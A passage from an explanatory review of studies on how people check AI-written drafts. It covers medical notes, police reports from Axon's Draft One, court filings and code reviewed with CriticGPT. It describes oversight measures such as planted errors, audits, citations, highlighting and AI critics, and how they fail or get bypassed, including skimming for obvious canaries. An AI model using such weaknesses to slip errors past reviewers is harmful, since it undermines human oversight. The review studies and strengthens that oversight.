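Forced engagement may also be more helpful to people who enjoy demanding thinking. Among participants who said they did, it raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% on questions with wrong suggestions. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount at the easier part of the task, which was picking out the ingredient to remove.

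### Students who wrote their own notes first

Choosing an ingredient takes seconds, but someone who writes a whole document before seeing the AI's version has to do all the drafting. Medical students did this in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, 2026). All 104 first-year students at Yale examined an actor playing a patient and wrote a note. Forty-seven volunteers then received an AI scribe's note of the same encounter and could use it to revise their own. Senior students scored both versions on ten elements without knowing which was which.

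The revised notes were about as good as the originals. The only notable change was that the "chief complaint" section, which gives the patient's main reason for coming, got worse. Fully acceptable entries fell from 21 to 16, and unacceptable ones rose from 3 to 7. A complete entry says how long the patient has had the symptom, but only 8 of the 47 AI notes did so in that section. Some students seem to have replaced their own complete entry with a shorter one that left out the duration.

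The evidence for this is weak (p = 0.05). With ten independent comparisons, there is a 40% chance that at least one will reach that level by luck. If the result is real, it is a striking error of omission, since the students had already written the missing fact down.

Talwalkar suggests that the AI notes may have made so little difference because the students wrote their own first. The study can't test this, because no students saw the AI's note first. The students' own notes were also good, which left little for the AI to improve.

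The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment also answered before seeing the advice, but wrong advice still led them to abandon many correct answers. Zhi and colleagues' essay experiment suggests that making people start alone may even backfire when they are short of time.

In a quicker version, reviewers would record their own judgment on only the most important points. A physician could read the patient's message and record how urgently the patient needs care before seeing the draft reply. A physician who had marked the vomiting child as an emergency would then have to reconcile that with a draft about stomach viruses. This would take seconds, but it wouldn't help a physician who missed the signs of ketoacidosis in the message.

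### Planted errors as a management tool

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes planting known errors, or "canaries", in the output of AI agents. A reviewer who misses one might get a break, a different task or more training. The paper does not test this proposal.

The best-known use of planted test errors is in airport security. In threat image projection, software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener then learns whether they caught it. This gives managers a miss rate, which ordinary screening can't provide.

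It also makes threats seem less rare, so screeners should need less evidence before reporting one. We can calculate the size of this effect for the reviewer in the earlier signal detection example, who has a *d′* of 2.3 and always uses the best threshold for the error rate they see. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 real drafts are wrong, and the employer adds 89 drafts with planted errors so that 10% of all the drafts are wrong.

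| | No planted errors | 89 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 71% | 42% |
| Real errors that escape | 14 | 8 |
| Right drafts needlessly rejected | 2 | 17 |

The reviewer catches about six more real errors but rejects 15 more good drafts. That is worthwhile only if missing an error does nearly three times as much harm as rejecting a good draft. This calculation leaves out any benefit from improved attention.

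Testing reviewers with planted errors also assumes that reviewers can't tell those errors from real ones. If the planted ones are more obvious, reviewers may learn to look only for those, and their scores will overstate how well they catch the AI's own mistakes.

Planted errors are better for measuring a team than a person. A reviewer who misses 10 of 20 could have a true miss rate from 27% to 73%, so disciplining someone over a handful of misses would be unfair.

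### Flying squirrels in police reports

Draft One, an AI tool sold by the Taser and body camera maker Axon, already includes planted errors. It turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a police report. A small but growing number of departments in Michigan use AI to help write reports, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026).

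An error in a police report can do serious harm because the report is often the only official account of an incident (Stanley, 2024, *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, American Civil Liberties Union).

Draft One leaves bracketed gaps for details that nobody spoke, and the officer must fill them in or delete them. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer then types their name under a statement, which each department can reword. In the standard wording, the officer confirms that they have reviewed the report in detail and are willing to testify to its accuracy. In one version of the software, officers can copy up to half of the draft in short pieces before they have to sign.

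Departments can also have Draft One insert obvious errors, such as a sentence about a flying squirrel. Officers can't copy or submit a report until they remove these errors. Few departments seem to want this. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn’t use it".

The feature is a weak test of whether officers read their reports. If an officer submits an unread draft, the software rejects it, and the officer can then skim for the odd sentence. Spotting a mention of a squirrel also takes much less care than noticing that the draft attributes a remark to the wrong person.

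A better test would change a plausible detail, record whether the officer corrected it, and restore the right version before anyone filed the report. But if the software failed to restore it, a made-up detail could end up as evidence in a criminal case. This risk is realistic, because Axon has told one police department about a bug that let officers get around Draft One's safeguards at least three times. A false detail could also alter the officer's memory. Stanley warns that what people learn after an event can change what they remember of it.

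Departments can instead require officers to change a minimum amount of text. But officers can edit a draft without checking it, as the messaging experiment showed, and an officer with an accurate draft would have to make pointless changes.

Stanley's proposal resembles the experiments in which people answer first. Officers would record a spoken account of what happened, and software would transcribe and tidy it. This would keep the officer's memory separate from the body camera's recording, so each could be checked against the other. Draft One now lets officers dictate or type details before it generates a draft, but they can skip this step, and Axon doesn't store what they say.

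Departments might not lose much time if officers gave their own account before seeing an AI draft. Stanley cites a randomised trial in one department in which officers with AI drafts finished their reports no faster than officers without them.

### What happens to the first draft

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, used public records from police agencies and Axon's manuals to examine how departments use Axon's Draft One. EFF (2025) found that the software did not keep its original draft after the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager explained this publicly by saying that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

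Some departments couldn't tell which of their reports had started as AI drafts. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, but only because its officers add a sentence saying they used Draft One. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no such sentence to search for and could not produce a list.

Axon says on its product page that officers must review and sign every report and that the software logs each use. But according to EFF's guide to requesting these records, the log covered only asking for a draft, signing the statement and changing the settings. Such a log can't show whether an officer read the draft, or how many officers tried to submit a report that still contained a planted error, such as a mention of a squirrel.

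Another Axon employee argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft either. The comparison is fair for an officer's own rewriting, but auditors need the AI's draft to tell how many of its errors the officer missed. Suppose auditors compare 100 finished reports with the recordings and find five errors. The officers missed 10% of the AI's errors if its drafts contained 50, but 83% if the drafts contained six.

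A California law, SB 524, now requires police departments to disclose the use of AI and to keep the first draft for as long as the final report, according to a release from the California State Senate. When the governor signed the law, EFF pointed out that Draft One could not meet the retention requirement unless Axon changed it or officers saved the drafts themselves. Axon appears to have changed it, because the 2026 user guide lists a report on the retention of original AI drafts.

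An auditor with the first draft, the final report and the recording could measure how often officers miss errors without planting any. But if the draft left out something the recording didn't capture, such as a gesture or a smell that nobody mentioned aloud, the auditor would miss it too.

### Rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals

Yu and colleagues, who found that as programmers gained experience they approved more of AI agents' code, recommend that teams rotate reviewers so that nobody reviews too much of it. They also suggest auditing reviewers who approve many changes in a row. Mitchell and colleagues likewise propose rotation and retrospective audits. No trial appears to have measured whether either proposal reduces the number of errors reviewers miss.

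Rotating reviewers makes sense if long experience with AI drafts makes them careless. But moving them from one agent's code to another's might do little good, because programmers who reviewed several agents' code became more approving of most of the agents. Mitchell and colleagues suggest alternating between versions of a task with and without AI, which would also keep people in practice at doing the work themselves. A drawback of rotation is that a newcomer to a project knows less about the code and may miss errors that a regular reviewer would catch.

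A long run of approvals is poor evidence of carelessness. In the invented example at the beginning, Reviewer A is perfect and Reviewer C does no better than chance, yet each has about an 8% chance of approving the next 50 drafts in a row. An alarm for runs of 50 would therefore go off equally often for both.

The audit that follows the alarm is more useful. A thorough recheck of the 50 approved drafts has a 92% chance of finding at least one error if they are reviewer C's and no chance if they are reviewer A's. But rechecking 50 randomly chosen approvals would work just as well, and a reviewer couldn't avoid it by occasionally rejecting a draft to break up the run.

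## Drafts that are easier to check

Warnings and forced pauses are meant to make the reviewer look harder. Software can also change the draft itself so that errors take less work to find, for instance by linking each claim to the page it came from. In Lijo's model of checking, halving the time it takes to find an error halves the number the reviewer misses.

### Court files with the evidence highlighted

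*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* tests this approach on debt collection cases in Los Angeles, where 6% of the people sued respond. Before a judge rules against the others, court attorneys have to check more than a dozen legal requirements. The files average about 55 pages, and attorneys spend about four minutes on each case.

The court's review lets errors through even without AI. The researchers re-examined 92 requests for a default judgment and found six with defects that should have stopped the judgment. The court had not rejected any of the 92 on the requirements the researchers checked, so it had approved the defective requests as readily as the rest, though six is a small number.

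For each requirement in turn, the assistant retrieves the relevant pages, copies out quotes and tables, and searches for them in the original file. It drops any quote it can't find there, so it shouldn't cite an invented passage. It then marks the requirement as satisfied or not and briefly explains why, with numbered citations. Clicking a citation opens the original page, usually with the passage highlighted. A reviewer checking the date of the debtor's last payment can read one sentence instead of searching the file.

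After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers chose at random which students got the assistant. Those with it judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the others, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. They also spent 26% less time on each requirement. The largest gains came where students had to search many pages for a particular fact. Assisted students made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt.

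Five of the seven requirements studied had at least one real defect. For those five, the published rates imply these totals:

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects missed (of 89) | 22 | 14 |
| Satisfied requirements needlessly rejected (of 931) | 128 | 70 |

The miss rate fell from 25% to 16%, but most of the improvement in overall accuracy came from fewer needless objections. Six of the eight additional defects caught concerned a single requirement, that the company must not ask for more than it did in its original complaint. The evidence that the assistant helps people catch defects is therefore weaker than it appears from the overall accuracy figure.

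The researchers planted no errors, so the assistant's mistakes were its own. Students caught most of its wrong recommendations but accepted some on requirements that unassisted students got right. The assistant alone was correct on about 93% of requirements. Students who used it were slightly more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance.

Court attorneys with four minutes per case might open fewer citations than students with ten. Citations are also better for showing that a file contains something than for showing that it doesn't. If the assistant reports that no document confirms the debtor's address, it has no passage to highlight, so the reviewer has to search the file.

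The experiment also had no group that saw the recommendations without citations. The students may have improved because they could check the advice quickly, or just because they followed software that was more accurate than they were.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Older experiments suggest that adding an explanation to the advice would not have been enough. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the people. Everyone who had its help saw its answer and confidence level, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or sentences that supported the answer, and for the test questions it was a short written argument.

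Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. They generally led people to accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong, so people did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception, where people shown the reasons for the AI's answer did somewhat better even when it was wrong.

Most of these explanations gave reasons to accept the AI's answer. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and the AI highlights only the praise, a reader can easily stop there. The highlighting makes the answer more believable without making it much easier to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that in most tasks no explanation makes verification easy.

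In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), 340 people had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half saw only the AI's answer, while the others also saw its route drawn through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people who saw the route could use it to check the answer.

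The drawn route reduced how often people accepted wrong answers in the largest mazes, but made no clear difference in small and medium-sized ones. In further experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow and when a correct answer earned them more money.

To see why the size of the maze matters, suppose that one answer in five is wrong and that catching a wrong answer is worth ten minutes of the reviewer's time. A reliable check is then worth at most two minutes.

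- If solving the maze takes one minute, the reviewer can afford to check with or without a drawn route.
- If solving it takes eight minutes and tracing the route takes one, the reviewer checks only when the route is there.
- If following the explanation takes eight minutes too, as it might with a long list of lefts and rights, the explanation changes nothing.

Errors in real drafts are seldom as visible as a route through a wall. For example, an explanation of why a vomiting child probably has a stomach virus could be true in every sentence and still leave out the signs of ketoacidosis.

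### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) made the comparison that the court experiment lacked. They asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. A fact-checking AI searched the web, picked out quotes, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups of workers saw different parts of this output.

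The main results cover the 280 sentences the AI was least sure about. When the AI's verdict was right, workers who saw only the search results and quotes were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, so the quotes did no harm. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were correct about 85% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted workers when it was wrong.

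By a later round, unassisted workers had become much better at the task with practice, and showing workers the quotes no longer helped. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence score, now made them less accurate overall. Experienced reviewers may therefore gain little from such a tool, and could become less accurate if it displays a verdict.

### Links that few people open

Many chatbots now link to sources but leave the reader to find the relevant passage. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult yes-or-no questions with help from an invented AI called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta was right, whether it explained its answer and whether it gave three links to sources. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta.

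| What Theta showed | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, while links without an explanation made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Even with these links, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones, which is close to rubber-stamping. Results would probably be better on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

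The links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Participants opened a link for only 26% of the answers that had any. Their final answers were right 60.1% of the time when they opened a link and 49.2% when they didn't. More careful people may open more links, so opening them may not have caused the whole difference.

Unopened links can also make an answer look better supported than it is. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised people's average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Several participants wrote that having sources made an answer more credible. The linked pages in this study were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but opening a page that repeated the AI's mistake would not help a reader catch it.

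Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but listed Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Three explanations is a small sample, and those questions may have been easier in other ways. But the result fits Fok's argument, because a reader could check the Brazil explanation with simple division.

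Outside experiments, people seem to open even fewer sources. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page included an AI-written summary, people went straight to one of the summary's first three cited sources in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to these pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

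These people were not accountable for anything, and many of their searches probably didn't need checking, so a doctor or lawyer would likely open more sources than they did. Still, an employer shouldn't assume that reviewers open the links in a draft. Software can easily record whether they do, and that record would be better evidence of checking than an approval.

### Marking the doubtful passages

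Software can mark the claims most likely to be wrong instead of supporting every claim. This is a finer-grained version of the traffic light in the diagnosis trial, and it works only if the software marks the right claims.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing which parts of AI-written code to highlight. Thirty programmers each corrected three short programs, with up to ten minutes for each. One program had no highlighting. In another, the highlighting marked the words and symbols to which the AI had given a low probability as it wrote. In the third, it marked the parts that other programmers had most often changed when correcting the same code.

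| Highlighting | Average time | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% |
| Low probability | 9.6 minutes | 30% |
| Likely to need changing | 8.6 minutes | 50% |

Marking improbable words didn't help. An AI may give a low probability to a good variable name because many other names would also work, and it can give a high probability to a mistake. Programmers worked faster when the parts likely to need changing were marked than when the improbable ones were, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Marking the parts likely to need changing also relied on people's earlier corrections to the same program, which a reviewer of a new draft can't count on having.

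Marks may also lead people to neglect the unmarked text. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the rest. Such methods often have the AI answer several times and mark whatever varies, so they miss any mistake the AI makes every time.

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether people read unmarked passages less carefully, but the programming experiment allows a rough check. Programmers who saw the better marks left 87.1% of the unmarked code unchanged, compared with about 87% of the same code for programmers who saw no marks, a figure calculated from the published averages. There is no sign that marking some parts made programmers correct the rest less often, but with 30 participants and a short time limit, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

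Highlighting can make people less critical when it marks what supports an answer rather than what is doubtful. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Some saw plain answers, while others saw highlighting that linked facts in the question to the steps that used them. Highlighting cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds. It raised the share of correct answers that students accepted from 79% to 84%, but it also raised the share of incorrect answers they accepted from 28% to 45%.

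If these rates held in ordinary use, highlighting would lead to more correct judgements whenever fewer than about a quarter of the answers were wrong. Even then, it would be a bad choice for an accountable reviewer if a missed error does much more harm than a needless objection.

An AI's confidence can also be used to decide which claims a person sees. Jain and colleagues accepted the fact-checking AI's verdict when its confidence was high and sent the other 15% of sentences to people, along with the AI's quotes. Using the majority verdict of several workers on each of those sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 91.3%. But a professional who had to sign off on all the sentences would be responsible for the 85% they hadn't read.

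### A second AI that looks for errors

A critic is an AI that reads a draft and points out possible errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code and described each one. They also checked that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't enforce this strictly.

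CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' lower catch rate mainly to writing fewer comments, and also to unfamiliar software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs.

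Other contractors started with CriticGPT's comments filled in and could keep, edit or delete them. Their reviews of code with bugs that people had found earlier were more complete than those of contractors working alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than reviews written without its help. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. They mainly removed false alarms, and don't seem to have found many errors that CriticGPT had missed.

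False alarms are hard to avoid, because a critic that raises more objections catches more real bugs but also reports more that don't exist. The problem also appears in a separate test on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT objected to one of these answers, a second reviewer who read the objection agreed 24% of the time that it had found a serious problem. Second reviewers who saw no criticism judged only 6% of the "flawless" answers to have a problem that serious.

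CriticGPT evidently found errors that the first contractor had missed. But the two percentages don't reliably measure its benefit, because it had selected the answers in the first group and its objections may have persuaded some people to give a lower rating than the answer deserved. In the other 76% of cases, someone read an objection that didn't lead to a much lower rating. Reading those extra objections may be worthwhile for code that controls a medical device, but not for a routine email.

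Later evidence is mixed. In the default-judgment experiment, an assistant that flagged unmet requirements made reviewers faster and more accurate. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, most forms of AI help didn't significantly improve accuracy on the difficult sentences. One group saw an AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. These workers did no worse than unassisted workers when the AI's own verdict was wrong, but no better when it was right, perhaps because they ignored both arguments.

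Critics have improved since 2024, but a reviewer who uses one still has to decide how far to trust it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that people given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could cancel out the benefit of having a person involved. A reviewer who believes a false criticism can spoil a good draft, but it is probably more dangerous to assume a draft is sound because the critic found nothing, since the reviewer may then stop looking.

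If a reviewer working alone misses half of the errors and a critic misses 30%, together they miss only 15%, as long as the reviewer still reads everything as carefully as before and the two miss errors independently. A reviewer who checks only what the critic flags can't catch the errors it misses, so at least 30% get through.

People and AI critics may well tend to miss the same errors. People find it hard to notice omissions, and so did the language models that Fox and colleagues tested. A critic may also share the drafting model's misunderstandings. CriticGPT and the research versions of ChatGPT started from the same underlying model, but CriticGPT's main tests used bugs that people had planted or already found. Those tests can't reveal natural errors that both people and the critic overlook.

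An employer should therefore measure the share of errors that the reviewer and critic miss when working together. These should include errors that the critic doesn't flag, to test whether the reviewer is still reading the rest of the draft.
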